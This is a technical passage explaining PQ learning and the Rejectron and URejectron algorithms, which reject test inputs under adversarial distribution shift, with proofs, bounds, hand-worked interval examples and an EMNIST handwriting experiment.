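$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\alpha a_i+(1-a_i)\,\mathbf 1[h(x_i)\ne f(x_i)]\big).$$

The learner doesn't know f, so it calculates the loss it would incur if each classifier in the version space were the target, then chooses the rejections that minimize the largest of these losses. This rule can reject far fewer inputs than the zero-error rule. For example, when all the training labels are 0, an interval that fits the data can contain test inputs from only one gap, so the learner has no reason to incur the loss from rejecting all the test inputs.

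The guarantee follows from a comparison with a learner who knows which inputs the adversary replaced:

1. The target is in the version space, so the true loss is at most the worst-case loss.
2. The learner minimises the worst-case loss, so it does at least as well as if it had rejected exactly the replaced inputs.
3. Rejecting those inputs costs α times their share of the test set. The remaining inputs are natural ones, on which any two classifiers that fit the training data rarely disagree.

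For a test distribution Q, the total variation distance takes the place of the share of replaced inputs, and the expected loss is at most

$$\alpha\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)+\frac{2d\log_2(3n)}{n}.$$

The bound is about 0.016 for the class of intervals with 10,000 training inputs, a total variation distance of 0.1 and a loss of 0.1 per rejection. A classifier that always answered could incur a loss of 0.1 from the unfamiliar tenth of the inputs alone.

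Kalai and Kanade also prove a tighter bound for distributions that overlap unevenly. When P is uniform from −1 to 1 and Q is uniform from 0 to 1, the bound above is about 0.056 and the tighter one is 0.012, with the same rejection penalty, class and sample size. The tighter bound is lower because accepting every input at most doubles the error rate, which adds less to the loss than the penalties for rejecting would.

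If P and Q are equal, the loss bound is of order d/n up to logarithmic factors, while errors and rejections in PQ learning can be of order √(d/n). The difference comes from regions that are rare under P and common under Q. Suppose d = 1, n = 10,000, and a region contains 1% of P and all of Q. A good classifier may still be wrong on 0.01% of P, and if all its errors lie in this region, its error rate under Q is 1%. A PQ learner must either risk that error rate or reject 1% of P. If each rejection instead adds a fixed loss, the learner can reject the region, and the distance term in the bound already covers that loss.

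If each rejection counts as a loss of α, someone has to choose α, and the loss bound does not limit false rejections separately. If an adversary replaces 3,000 of 10,000 inputs, a learner could reject 3,000 natural inputs, label all the replaced ones correctly and still satisfy the bound. A hospital or platform that must keep serving ordinary users may therefore prefer the PQ guarantee. The bound for Q also holds only on average, since the number of unfamiliar inputs in a particular test set varies by chance.

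### When the test inputs are available

The reviewer also objected that, for natural shifts, a developer would have to know that P was unrepresentative, collect inputs from Q and then leave them unlabelled. This objection has some force when the developer could label a sample. But systems in use receive unlabelled inputs anyway, and labelling them is sometimes forbidden. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a message classifier trained on public messages and used on private ones, which privacy rules may prevent anyone from reading.

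A stored batch can also help with inputs that arrive later. A PQ learner's S applies to future inputs from the same Q. Kalai and Kanade handle a new input by replacing one of the stored test inputs with it and rerunning their method, so every decision requires a full run.

If answers cannot wait, rejecting inputs afterwards can still be useful, as with the nightly check of an image filter. In the COVID example, each early scan might have looked normal by itself, but many similar scans together would have been suspicious. Rejecting that group weeks later would not have corrected the first patients' results, but it could have alerted doctors to a new disease.

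## Rejectron: rejecting where a competing classifier disagrees

Goldwasser and colleagues meet both definitions with an algorithm called Rejectron, which looks for one competing classifier at a time. Unlike the zero-error rule, Rejectron acts on a disagreement only if that disagreement affects more than a fraction ε of the test inputs.

### The algorithm line by line

The learner has n labelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance ε. It also keeps a set S of accepted inputs, which initially contains every possible input.

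1. Run ERM on the training data to get a classifier h.
2. Search the class C for the classifier c with the highest score s(c).
3. If that score is at most ε, stop and return h with the current S.
4. Otherwise remove from S every input that c and h label differently, and go back to step 2.

The score rises with disagreement on accepted test inputs and falls with disagreement on training inputs:

$$s(c)=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\text{test inputs in } S \text{ with } c(x)\neq h(x)\}\;-\;\frac{\Lambda}{n}\,\#\{\text{training inputs with } c(x)\neq h(x)\}.$$

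The weight Λ is n + 1. A single disagreement on a training input lowers c's score by (n + 1)/n, which is more than 1, while disagreements on test inputs raise it by at most 1 in total. So any c that mislabels even one training input has a negative score. Since h scores zero, the search never selects such a c, and every classifier that triggers a rejection belongs to the version space. Goel and colleagues call these competing classifiers **validators**.

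Rejectron therefore rejects only inputs in the disagreement region. If the training data determine an input's label, Rejectron accepts the input, however strange it looks. Rejectron differs from the zero-error rule by ignoring disagreements that involve too few test inputs.

For linear classifiers in the plane, Goldwasser and colleagues draw two groups of test inputs that the algorithm rejects. One lies far from all the training data, where a slightly different line still fits the training labels but changes the prediction. The other is a dense cluster close to the negative training inputs. A line could separate the whole cluster from the negatives, so all of it might be positive. A few stray inputs in the same place would not justify rejection.

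The set S can be infinite, but the computer only has to store h and the validators c₁, …, c_T. It accepts a new input if they all give it the same label.

### Finding a validator with one ERM call

Step 2 asks for a classifier that agrees with h in one place and disagrees with it in another. An ordinary ERM procedure can find one if it receives an artificial dataset, built as follows:

- Each training input appears Λ times, with the label that h gives it.
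- Each test input still in S appears once, with the opposite of the label that h gives it.

Let A be the number of test inputs still in S. A classifier c makes Λ errors for each training input on which it differs from h, and one error for each accepted test input on which it agrees with h. Counting these up gives

$$\text{errors of } c \text{ on the artificial dataset} = A - n\cdot s(c).$$

A does not depend on c, so the classifier with the fewest errors has the highest score, and one call to ERM finds it.

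With 100,000 training inputs and as many test inputs, the artificial dataset has about 10 billion rows. Almost all of them are copies, so an ERM procedure that accepts weights needs only 200,000. The optimization is a harder problem than the dataset's size, because usually no classifier in C fits the flipped labels perfectly and ERM has to find the one with the lowest error. As Klivans and colleagues point out, this is NP-hard for some very simple classes, and Rejectron needs such a procedure even when P is a Gaussian. The weight n + 1 also assumes error-free training labels, and a smaller weight works better when the labels are noisy.

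### A run by hand

Let C be the class of all intervals, including the empty one, which labels every number 0. The training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, all labeled 0, so n = 10 and Λ = 11. Six of the ten test inputs lie between 4 and 5, at 4.1, 4.2, 4.4, 4.5, 4.7 and 4.9. The other four are at 1.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 9.5, each the only test input between two consecutive training inputs. The tolerance ε is 0.2, and ERM happens to return the empty interval as h.

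In the first round, the artificial dataset contains 110 rows labeled 0 (eleven copies of each training input) and ten rows labeled 1 (the test inputs). Some of the candidates compare as follows.

| Candidate c | Errors on training copies | Errors on test inputs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty interval (h itself) | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| An interval around 7.5 only | 0 | 9 | 0.1 |
| [4.1, 4.9] | 0 | 4 | 0.6 |
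| [1.5, 2.5], which contains 2 | 11 | 8 | −0.9 |
| [2.5, 4.9], which contains 3 and 4 | 22 | 3 | −1.5 |

The interval from 4.1 to 4.9 has the highest score. (Slightly longer intervals that stay between 4 and 5 score the same, and ERM may return any of them.) This score is above 0.2, so Rejectron removes everything from 4.1 to 4.9 from S.

Four test inputs are left in the second round. No interval can contain two of them without also containing a training input, so the best score is 0.1. The algorithm stops because this is below the tolerance. The final classifier rejects the numbers from 4.1 to 4.9 and labels all others 0.

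As with the earlier counting rule, the target must fit inside one gap, so it can contain at most one of the four accepted test inputs. Rejectron therefore mislabels at most one of the ten test inputs. The zero-error rule would have rejected all ten. If P were uniform from 0 to 10, the stretch Rejectron rejects would contain 8% of P.

ERM could also have returned a different h that fits the training data, such as [4.3, 4.6]. One of the best validators is then [4.7, 4.9], which differs from h on four test inputs. If ERM picks it, Rejectron rejects those inputs, 4.4, 4.5, 4.7 and 4.9. The best remaining validator is [4.1, 4.2], with a score of exactly 0.2, so the algorithm stops and labels 4.1 and 4.2 as 0, though both labels may be wrong. The rejected inputs depend on the initial h, but the share of errors stays within ε in either case.

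### Why the errors stay below ε

The target f is one of the classifiers in the search. It fits the training data, and so does h, so f has no penalty in its score. What remains is the share of test inputs that are in S and that h labels differently from f. These are exactly the accepted errors:

$$s(f)=\text{share of test inputs that Rejectron accepts and mislabels}.$$

The loop stops only when no classifier scores above ε. As long as the accepted errors exceed ε, f itself would score above ε as a validator, so the loop cannot stop. This argument only requires f to be among the classifiers searched. The search may never pick f, and the learner never identifies it.

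This argument uses no probability and holds for every training set and every test set, including one built by an adversary who has read the code and knows h. The adversary can still get some errors through by staying under the threshold. With 100,000 test inputs and a tolerance of 2.7%, up to 2,700 copies of a mislabelled input may pass, but more than that trigger another round.

### Why few inputs from P end up rejected

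Each validator agrees with h on every training input, so Rejectron rejects no training inputs. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs from S, so the loop runs for at most 1/ε rounds.

If a region is fixed in advance and has probability r under P, all n training inputs miss it with probability (1 − r)ⁿ, which is tiny unless r is small. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to Rejectron, because its region depends on the training data and on test inputs that an adversary may have chosen to cause as many false rejections as possible. A region chosen with enough freedom could avoid every training input and still cover nearly all of P, as happens with the zero-error rule when all the labels are 0.

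The proof therefore has to count the different regions the algorithm could produce. Sauer's lemma, a standard result about the VC dimension, limits the number of ways a class can label a given set of points. For m points and VC dimension d, the number is at most about m^d, which for large m is far below the 2^m possible labellings. For example, intervals can label 20 points on a line in only 211 of the more than one million possible ways.

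Consider the transductive setting, where n natural test inputs come from P before the adversary replaces any of them. The proof runs as follows:

1. Draw 2n inputs from P and split them at random into n training inputs and n natural test inputs. This gives the same distribution as drawing the two groups separately.
2. The class can label the 2n inputs in at most (2n)^d ways. Rejectron's decisions on them depend only on the labels from h and from T validators, so there are at most (2n)^{d(T+1)} possible patterns of rejection.
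3. Take one pattern that rejects s of the 2n inputs. Rejectron can produce it only if all s fall among the natural test inputs. The first does so with probability 1/2, the second with probability (n − 1)/(2n − 1), which is slightly less, and so on. The probability for all s is at most 2^{−s}.
4. The probability that any pattern spares all the training inputs and rejects at least a fraction r of the natural test inputs is therefore at most (2n)^{d(T+1)} · 2^{−rn}.

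Setting this last quantity equal to δ and using T + 1 ≤ 2/ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\text{share of natural test inputs rejected}\ \le\ \frac1n\left(\frac{2d}{\varepsilon}\log_2(2n)+\log_2\frac1\delta\right).$$

The adversary's test set can influence which validators the search finds, but the count includes the regions produced by every choice of h and validators, so the bound holds for any test set the adversary could submit.

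The bound on rejections loosens as the tolerance ε shrinks, because a smaller ε permits more rounds. More rounds permit a more intricate rejected region, which can avoid the training inputs without being rare under P. For intervals with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, a tolerance of 10% limits the rejected share of natural test inputs to 0.7%. At a tolerance of 1% the limit is 7%, and at 0.1% it is 70%. Apart from the small δ term, the limit is inversely proportional to ε.

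### Another reason why few validators are enough

Rejectron chooses its validators greedily, by highest score. Goel and colleagues choose theirs at random and still need only about 1/ρ of them, where ρ is the share of test inputs on which a dangerous disagreement may go unnoticed.

Their proof uses a game. A challenger draws one classifier from a distribution over the version space, and a defender draws K validators. The challenger wins on a test input if its classifier disagrees with h there and none of the validators does. Suppose the defender knows the challenger's distribution and draws all K validators from it. All K + 1 classifiers then come from the same distribution, and the challenger wins only if its classifier is the only one that disagrees with h. By symmetry, each classifier is equally likely to be that one, so the challenger wins with probability at most 1/(K + 1).

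The defender doesn't know which classifier in the version space is f. But by the minimax theorem from game theory, if the defender has a good reply to every distribution the challenger might use, then it also has one random way of choosing validators that works against all of them, including a challenger who always plays f.

A single random draw of validators can turn out badly, so the algorithm draws several sets and uses them all together. Nine sets are enough for δ = 0.01. The size of each set depends only on ρ, not on the number of classifiers or what the inputs look like. But the sample size needed to limit rejections depends on the richness of the class, as it does for Rejectron.

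### The guarantees in numbers

Choosing ε so that the limits on errors and on rejections are about equal gives the transductive guarantee, Theorem 5.3 of Goldwasser and colleagues. Let

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{2d\log_2(2n)}{n}}+\frac1n\log_2\frac1\delta .$$

If Rejectron runs with ε = ε\*, then with probability at least 1 − δ, it accepts and mislabels at most a fraction ε\* of the test set and rejects at most a fraction ε\* of the natural test inputs, whatever test set the adversary submits. For d = 2, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, ε\* is about 2.7%.

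Theorem 5.2 is the PQ guarantee, which concerns future inputs from P and Q. The proof needs an additional step for each distribution, because a low rate on a sample must imply a low rate on the distribution it came from. Both steps again use Sauer's lemma to count the possible regions. The constants are larger as a result:

$$\varepsilon^*=\sqrt{\frac{8d\ln(2n)}{n}}+\frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n},\qquad \Pr\big[\mathrm{err}_Q\le 2\varepsilon^*\ \text{and}\ \mathrm{rej}_P\le\varepsilon^*\big]\ge 1-\delta .$$

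For d = 2, n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.0442 and the other term is 0.0006, so ε\* is about 0.045. Rejectron then has an error rate of at most about 9% under Q and rejects at most about 4.5% of P. It needs at most 22 rounds of rejection, and so at most 24 ERM calls, counting the one that finds h and the one that ends the loop.

These guarantees are modest for 100,000 labelled examples of a concept as simple as an interval. With the same numbers, a standard bound limits the error rate of a classifier that always answers to about 0.09% when Q equals P. Rejectron would need about 11 million training inputs and as many test inputs to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% under Q. In the run with ten inputs, the formulas guarantee nothing about future inputs. But the guarantee holds for every P and every Q, even if Q never produces an input that P could produce.

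The proofs still hold if an adversary adds training inputs, as long as their labels are correct. Extra examples shrink the version space, but f stays in it, and the argument requires only that n of the training inputs come from P. The weight Λ must then exceed the total number of training inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues also remark that the PQ analysis could cover a Q chosen with knowledge of h, but they don't write this out because the notation becomes cumbersome.

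Mixing inputs from P into the test set, as described earlier for limiting errors on P, also works with several test distributions. A platform with three groups of users could mix equal parts of unlabelled inputs from P and from each group, then run Rejectron once on the mixture. The tolerance must then be four times smaller, which requires about 16 times as much data.

### Why no learner can do much better

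Rejectron's rate of √(d/n) is much slower than the d/n of ordinary learning, but Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some concept classes no algorithm can improve on it by more than logarithmic factors.

The proof uses the class of functions that assign 1 to exactly d whole numbers and 0 to all others. For d = 1 and n = 20,000, the training distribution P is uniform over the whole numbers from 1 to 160,000, and Q is uniform over those from 1 to 400. One number, chosen at random from the first 400, has the label 1.

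Each number has a probability of about 12% of appearing in the training data. About 353 of the first 400 don't appear, and the special number is probably one of them. In that case all the training labels are 0, and nothing distinguishes one unseen number from another. The learner can treat the unseen numbers below 400 in three ways:

- Rejecting them costs about 353/160,000 of P, or 0.22%.
- Labelling them 0 is wrong for the special number, which makes up 1/400 of Q, or 0.25%.
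- Labelling them 1 is wrong for nearly all of them, or about 88% of Q.

Rejecting only some of the unseen numbers lowers one kind of loss but raises the other, without reducing the total. If Q equaled P, the learner could label everything 0 and be wrong on only one input in 160,000.

The square root comes from the adversary's choice of how many numbers Q covers. If Q covers the first k numbers, refusing to classify the unseen ones rejects about k/(8n) of P, and accepting them as 0 misclassifies about d/k of Q. A larger k increases the first fraction and reduces the second, but their product is always d/(8n). The adversary therefore does best to make them equal by choosing k = √(8dn), and both are then √(d/(8n)). To halve the loss, the learner needs four times as many labelled examples.

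Unlabelled inputs from Q don't help against this construction, and only more labels can reduce the loss. Q is the same whichever number is special, so even a learner that knows both distributions exactly faces the same choice.

The argument also applies to intervals. With d = 1, each function in the class assigns 1 to a single whole number, and some interval does the same. An algorithm that learned intervals faster would also learn this class faster, which the proof rules out.

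The upper and lower bounds depend on d and n in the same way, but their constants differ widely. For intervals with 20,000 training inputs and δ = 0.01, Theorem 5.2 guarantees an error rate below 19% and a rejection rate below 9.5%, while the construction above forces a combined loss of only about 0.2%. Actual performance could lie anywhere between the two, and on benign data it may be even better.

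Problems where the correct answer is itself random require more labelled examples. Goel and colleagues study learners that imitate an expert, and confirm that the number of examples must grow like 1/ε² when the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. If the expert chooses its actions at random, the number must grow at least like 1/ε³, even for single decisions and with P and Q known. This bound assumes that the learner's policy comes from the given class, as it does in Rejectron. At a tolerance of 1%, going from 1/ε² to 1/ε³ multiplies the number of examples by 100, ignoring constants.

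### The test set has to be large as well

A learner with many labeled training inputs can still fail if it sees too few test inputs. In the transductive setting, Goldwasser and colleagues prove a lower bound of order √(d/min(m, n)), where m is the number of test inputs and n is the number of training inputs.

Suppose the learner has a million training inputs, drawn uniformly from the whole numbers up to 8 million, and again only one number has the label 1. There are 10,000 natural test inputs. The adversary picks 100 of them that have the label 0 and don't appear in the training data. It also adds the number with the label 1 if that number is missing from the training data, which is about 88% likely. Then it submits each of these 101 numbers 99 times and fills the one remaining place in the test set with a harmless number.

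The learner sees 101 unfamiliar numbers, all equally frequent. If it rejects them, it rejects 100 of the 10,000 natural test inputs, or 1%. If it labels them all 0, it makes 99 errors, also about 1%. Labelling them all 1 would produce 9,900 errors. The loss of 1% matches √(d/m) for d = 1 and m = 10,000. A larger training set would not help if P were spread over correspondingly more numbers.

This adversary relies on having seen the natural test inputs. In PQ learning, where the test inputs come from a fixed Q, the 2020 paper leaves open whether far fewer test inputs would be enough. Goldwasser and colleagues thought a similar construction would probably give a lower bound with a term of order 1/m, a much weaker requirement than 1/√m. If 1/m turned out to be the true rate, a learner aiming for 1% would need on the order of a hundred test inputs for each ten thousand training inputs.

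Barooti, Głuch and Urbanke (2023), in *Breaking a Classical Barrier for Classifying Arbitrary Test Examples*, study a different model, in which an honest source of test inputs holds quantum states that encode P and answers the learner's checks. They prove that the number of test inputs need not grow with d in this model, although their protocol may discard nearly everything an honest source sends.

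## Pairs of classifiers chosen without any labels

Rejectron compares every validator with h, so it needs the training labels. Goldwasser and colleagues also propose an unsupervised version, URejectron, which searches for two classifiers that agree on the training inputs but disagree on many test inputs. It rejects the inputs on which they differ.

The learner has n unlabelled training inputs, n unlabelled test inputs and a tolerance ε. The set S of accepted inputs again starts out containing every possible input.

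1. Search C for the pair of classifiers c and c′ with the highest score s(c, c′).
2. If that score is at most ε, stop and return S.
3. Otherwise remove from S every input that c and c′ label differently, and go back to step 1.

The score has the same form as before, with c′ in place of h:

$$s(c,c')=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\text{test inputs in } S \text{ with } c(x)\neq c'(x)\}\;-\;\frac{\Lambda}{n}\,\#\{\text{training inputs with } c(x)\neq c'(x)\}.$$

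As in Rejectron, the weight Λ is n + 1, so the search never picks a pair that differs on a training input, and the loop runs for at most 1/ε rounds. URejectron returns only the set S. The classifier h that labels the accepted inputs comes from a separate training run.

### The ten numbers again, without their labels

In the earlier run by hand, the training inputs were the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the tolerance was 0.2. Six test inputs ranged from 4.1 to 4.9, and the other four were 1.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 9.5.

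Two intervals can agree on every training input and still differ in two gaps. For example, [4.1, 7.5] and [5, 7] both contain 5, 6 and 7 and no other whole number, but only the first contains 7.5 and the six test inputs between 4 and 5. This pair scores 0.7, and no pair scores higher. URejectron rejects every number on which the two intervals differ, including seven of the ten test inputs. A pair can differ on at most two of the remaining three, which gives a score of exactly 0.2, so the algorithm stops.

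When all the training labels were 0, Rejectron rejected six test inputs. The difference between Rejectron and URejectron is larger if the labels are 1 from 3 to 8 and 0 elsewhere. Every interval that fits those labels contains 7.5 and everything from 4 to 5, so the labels there are certain. Only the label of 2.5 is undetermined, and one test input in ten is below the tolerance, so Rejectron accepts everything, while URejectron still rejects seven inputs.

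### Which extra inputs it rejects

Rejectron rejects only inputs in the disagreement region, where two classifiers that fit the labels differ. URejectron can also reject inputs outside this region, because c and c′ only have to agree with each other on the training inputs and may both contradict the training labels. Goldwasser and colleagues draw an example with linear classifiers in the plane, in which URejectron rejects a group of test inputs that Rejectron accepts.

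This can happen when a cluster lies directly behind the positive training inputs, as seen from the negative ones. Any line that fits the labels puts the cluster on the positive side. But another line can put the cluster on its positive side and all the training inputs on its negative side, while a more distant line puts everything on its negative side. These two lines agree on the training inputs but differ on the cluster, so URejectron rejects it.

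The same applies to the number 1,000 in the first interval example. Every interval that fits the labels assigns 0 to it, yet URejectron rejects it if more than a fraction ε of the test inputs lie that far out. URejectron therefore behaves somewhat like a novelty detector, but it rejects only large groups of test inputs that a pair of classifiers in C can split off, not a few isolated oddities.

The extra rejections fall mainly on inputs that P rarely produces. Suppose Q equals P, both are spread continuously along the line, n is 100,000 and the tolerance is 2.7%. URejectron would then reject an input only if two intervals differed on more than 2,700 test inputs, all within two gaps between neighbouring training inputs. Such a gap contains about one test input on average, and it is practically impossible for one to contain even 1,000, so URejectron accepts everything.

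### One accepted set for every target

Theorem 5.6 of Goldwasser and colleagues (Theorem 4.5 in the conference version) gives URejectron the same limits as Rejectron in the transductive setting. Let ε\* be the tolerance from Theorem 5.3, the earlier guarantee for Rejectron, and run URejectron with ε = ε\*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the training inputs and the natural test inputs, two limits hold for every test set the adversary could submit and every target f in C:

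- If ERM finds h from the training inputs with f's labels, then h mislabels accepted inputs that make up at most a fraction ε\* of the test set.
- At most a fraction ε\* of the natural test inputs lie outside S.

The corresponding theorem for Rejectron fixes f before the learner draws any data, whereas here f can be chosen last, even after someone has seen S. A platform that filters images for nudity, weapons and forged documents would need three classifiers, but it could use one accepted set for all three if their targets belong to C.

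The search limits h's errors because it considers every pair in C, including h and f. Both label every training input correctly, so they agree there, and their score is exactly the share of test inputs that lie in S and that h mislabels. The loop stops only when no pair scores above ε, so this share is at most ε for every f.

For the limit on rejections, the proof again counts patterns:

1. The class can label the 2n training and natural test inputs in at most (2n)^d ways, so a round has at most (2n)^{2d} pairs of labellings to choose from.
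2. Over at most 1/ε rounds, this allows at most (2n)^{2d/ε} patterns of rejection.
3. As before, any one pattern spares all the training inputs and rejects a fraction r of the natural test inputs with probability at most 2^{−rn}.

Multiplying the last two numbers and setting the product equal to δ gives the same formula as for Rejectron, but only because the proof for Rejectron rounds up. Rejectron adds one classifier per round to h, while URejectron adds two. For intervals with n = 100,000 and δ = 0.01, the loop runs for at most 37 rounds, so Rejectron uses up to 38 classifiers and URejectron up to 74. Without the rounding, the limit on rejected natural inputs is about 1.3% for Rejectron and 2.6% for URejectron.

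### Adding a classifier afterwards

A developer can compute S before anyone labels the training inputs, then combine it with a separately trained classifier. The error bound holds for any h in C that fits the training labels, however the developer found it. The developer can also use S with a classifier from outside C, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

URejectron can also be used when the classifier has more than two labels. Rejectron's artificial dataset gives test inputs the opposite of h's label, but there is no single opposite when the labels are, for example, eight letters. URejectron avoids this problem because it doesn't use labels. Goldwasser and colleagues prove their theorem for two labels, but they recommend URejectron's accepted set for problems with several.

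A weaker limit on errors does carry over. We can split the task into eight yes-or-no questions, such as "is this an a?". Suppose that, for each question, both the correct answers and h's answers come from classifiers in C. Then the inputs in S on which h answers a given question wrongly make up at most a fraction ε of the test set. Across all eight questions, the number of wrong answers on S is at most 8ε times the size of the test set. Each mislabeled input produces exactly two wrong answers. For example, if h mistakes a d for an a, it is wrong on the questions about a and d. The inputs in S that h mislabels therefore make up at most 4ε of the test set.

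### The disagreement class and its oracle

The search for a pair of classifiers becomes an ordinary learning problem if a single function represents the pair. The exclusive or (XOR) of two classifiers c and c′, written c ⊕ c′, assigns 1 to every input they label differently and 0 to every other input. The **disagreement class** C ⊕ C contains the XOR of every pair of classifiers in C. For intervals, it consists of single intervals and unions of two (ignoring endpoints), and its VC dimension is 4, compared with 2 for the intervals themselves. For lines in the plane, a typical member assigns 1 to two opposite wedges between crossing lines.

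URejectron needs an ERM oracle for this class. In each round it builds an artificial dataset like Rejectron's, but with every training input labelled 0 and every accepted test input labelled 1. One call to the oracle then finds the function with the fewest errors, which again belongs to the pair with the highest score.

Goldwasser and colleagues describe URejectron's oracle as stronger than Rejectron's. Rejectron already has h, so it can turn "disagree with h" into a labelling task for one unknown classifier, while URejectron has to find both classifiers at once. A few classes, such as parity functions, don't have this extra difficulty. A parity function assigns 1 when an odd number of selected bits are 1. The XOR of two parity functions is another parity function, so the disagreement class is no larger than the original.

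### Why one distinguisher from the class is not enough

Each round of URejectron trains a distinguisher to separate training inputs, labeled 0 in the artificial dataset, from test inputs, labeled 1. A simpler method would train one distinguisher from C and reject whatever it flags as a test input. This fails even when C consists of threshold classifiers. Suppose the training inputs are below 2 and above 4, with a cluster of test inputs at 3. A threshold that flags the cluster also flags every training input above 4. A pair of thresholds at 2.5 and 3.5 can isolate the cluster, because they agree on all the training inputs and disagree on the cluster.

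Kalai and Kanade use their four-point example to make the same point about lines through the origin. P produces u and −u, and Q adds v and −v, which a learner should reject. Every line through the origin separates u from −u and v from −v, so a distinguisher of this kind always flags one of the training inputs and only one of the inputs it should reject. A line that misses the origin can't separate the two pairs either, because the segment from u to −u crosses the segment from v to −v.

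Two classifiers from the same class can do it together. Let u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Let c assign 1 when the sum of the coordinates is positive, and let c′ assign 1 when the first coordinate is larger than the second.

| Input | c | c′ | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| −u = (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| v = (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| −v = (0, −1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

About half of the test inputs are v or −v, so this pair scores about 0.5. URejectron rejects both points in the first round and then stops. Rejectron would reject the same two points if it started with c as h and found c′ as a validator. Kalai and Kanade's remedy is to split the inputs by predicted label before training any distinguishers.

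A single neural network, used as the distinguisher, could easily separate the four points. The limit on errors holds for any class of distinguishers that contains C ⊕ C, provided the learner repeats the search until no distinguisher scores above ε. The limit on rejections depends on how rich the class is, because a distinguisher that can memorise the training inputs could flag everything else, including new inputs from P.

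### The test on handwritten letters

Goldwasser and colleagues tried the idea in 2020 on EMNIST, a public collection of handwritten letters. They used eight lower-case letters (a, d, e, h, l, n, r and t) because each had more than 10,000 images. They set aside 3,000 images of each letter and trained on the other 7,000, for a total of 56,000 training images.

They built two test sets, one adversarial and one natural, of 48,000 images each. Half of each set was the 24,000 lower-case images they had set aside. The rest of the adversarial set imitated a spammer who has found a few errors. For each letter, they took the first of the set-aside images that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 near-copies, each with one pixel's brightness changed by at most 4 on a 256-step scale. The rest of the natural set was 3,000 capitals of each letter, with A counting as the same letter as a.

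One model learned to identify the letters, and a second learned to tell training images from test images. The system rejected an image when the second model's score for "training image" fell below a threshold. Experiments tested this method with a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, and with a small neural network. The forest mislabeled 3.6% of ordinary letters and the network mislabeled 1.3% when they could not reject any images.

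A rough calculation shows why a threshold can work. There are 56,000 ordinary letters in training and 24,000 in each test set, so an ideal distinguisher gives them a score of 0.7. Near-copies appear only in the test set and score close to 0. Any threshold well between these scores rejects the near-copies and keeps the ordinary letters.

On both test sets, suitable thresholds gave a low rejection rate on P and a low error rate on accepted test images. The rejected images were mostly near-copies or capitals. (The error rate here is a share of the accepted images only.)

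For comparison, SelectiveNet, which has a built-in reject option, was trained on the same lower-case letters with a target of accepting 70% of inputs.

| Images | SelectiveNet's rejection rate | SelectiveNet's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary lower-case letters | 21.08% | 0.02% |
| Natural set, half capitals | 45.89% | 0.81% |
| Adversarial set, half near-copies | 24.04% | 76.78% |

SelectiveNet did well on the natural set without seeing any test images in advance, although it rejected a fifth of ordinary letters. If it rejected the reserved lower-case letters at that rate, it rejected about 71% of the capitals and read at least 94% of the rest correctly. The capitals therefore give little evidence that unlabelled test inputs are necessary. The near-copies give much stronger evidence, since the 76.78% figure presumably covers only them.

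The experiment used a single round with a distinguisher, without the weight Λ or an explicit pair of classifiers, so it didn't test the full pair-based algorithm. A reviewer of the paper by Goldwasser and colleagues called this a baseline and asked for a comparison with the full algorithm over several rounds. The reviewer also found the adversarial set too easy, since thousands of near-copies of a few images are simple to spot, and suggested blending pairs of misclassified images instead. The authors replied that they would leave a fuller evaluation to future work, and the reviewer kept the original score.

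Goldwasser and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that a plain distinguisher may be adequate in some applications, but that the guarantees require a more sophisticated algorithm. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction* (2021) and *Two Heads are Actually Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2024) also used the simple form in later tests on deep networks, and attacks got past it in both.

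## Noisy labels and targets that change

Rejectron's guarantee assumes that the target f belongs to the concept class C, that the training labels are correct, and that f still gives the correct labels when the classifier is used. The limit on errors depends on f being among the validators that the search can pick, and f may not be among them if any of these assumptions fails.

Suppose the training inputs are the whole numbers from 1 to 10 and the target is the interval from 3 to 6, but someone mistakenly records the label of 6 as 0. ERM may then return h = [3, 5.5], which fits all ten labels. Every other interval that fits them also leaves out 6, so if all ten test inputs are 6, Rejectron accepts them and its error rate is 100%.

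The weight Λ causes this failure. With Λ = 11, the target gains 1 point for disagreeing with h on all the test inputs and loses 1.1 for disagreeing on one training input, so its score is −0.1. With Λ = 2, its score would be 0.8, and Rejectron would reject the number 6. But a smaller weight also lets Rejectron use validators that contradict correct training labels, so it may reject more inputs from P.

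### When the best classifier is only nearly right

Goldwasser and colleagues analyse this trade-off in what they call a semi-agnostic setting. Labels may be anything, as long as some f in C disagrees with at most a fraction η of them in training and at most η̃ in use. The error rate now counts accepted inputs whose actual label differs from the prediction. This setting covers labelling mistakes, targets slightly outside C and small changes in the target. (Programs that imitate an expert have a similar problem if no policy in their class matches the expert's behaviour.) The learner must know η, unlike in ordinary agnostic learning.

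When training and use have the same distribution, ERM's error rate approaches η or less as the data grow. Under distribution shift, no learner can guarantee anything close to that. For every η up to one half and every sample size, there is a problem with η̃ = 0 on which

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{err}_Q+\mathrm{rej}_P\big]\ \ge\ \sqrt{\eta/8}.$$

For η = 0.02, the right-hand side is 5%.

The proof uses the class of functions that assign 1 to a single whole number. For η = 0.02, the construction is as follows:

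- P produces each of the numbers from 1 to 10 with probability 1%, and the number 11 the rest of the time. All the training labels are 0.
- Q is uniform over the numbers from 1 to 10. One of them, chosen at random, has the label 1 in use.

The function that assigns 1 to this special number makes no errors in use and disagrees with 1% of the training labels, which is within the limit of 2%. The learner may see each number thousands of times, always with the label 0, so it can't tell which one is special. Rejecting all ten numbers rejects 10% of P. Labelling them all 0 gives an error rate of 10% under Q, and labelling them all 1 gives 90%. If the learner rejects some and labels the others 0, each number it rejects adds one percentage point to the rejection rate and takes one point off the expected error rate, so the sum stays at 10%. The general bound is half as large because the adversary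 must use a whole number of candidates, and the proof allows for rounding.

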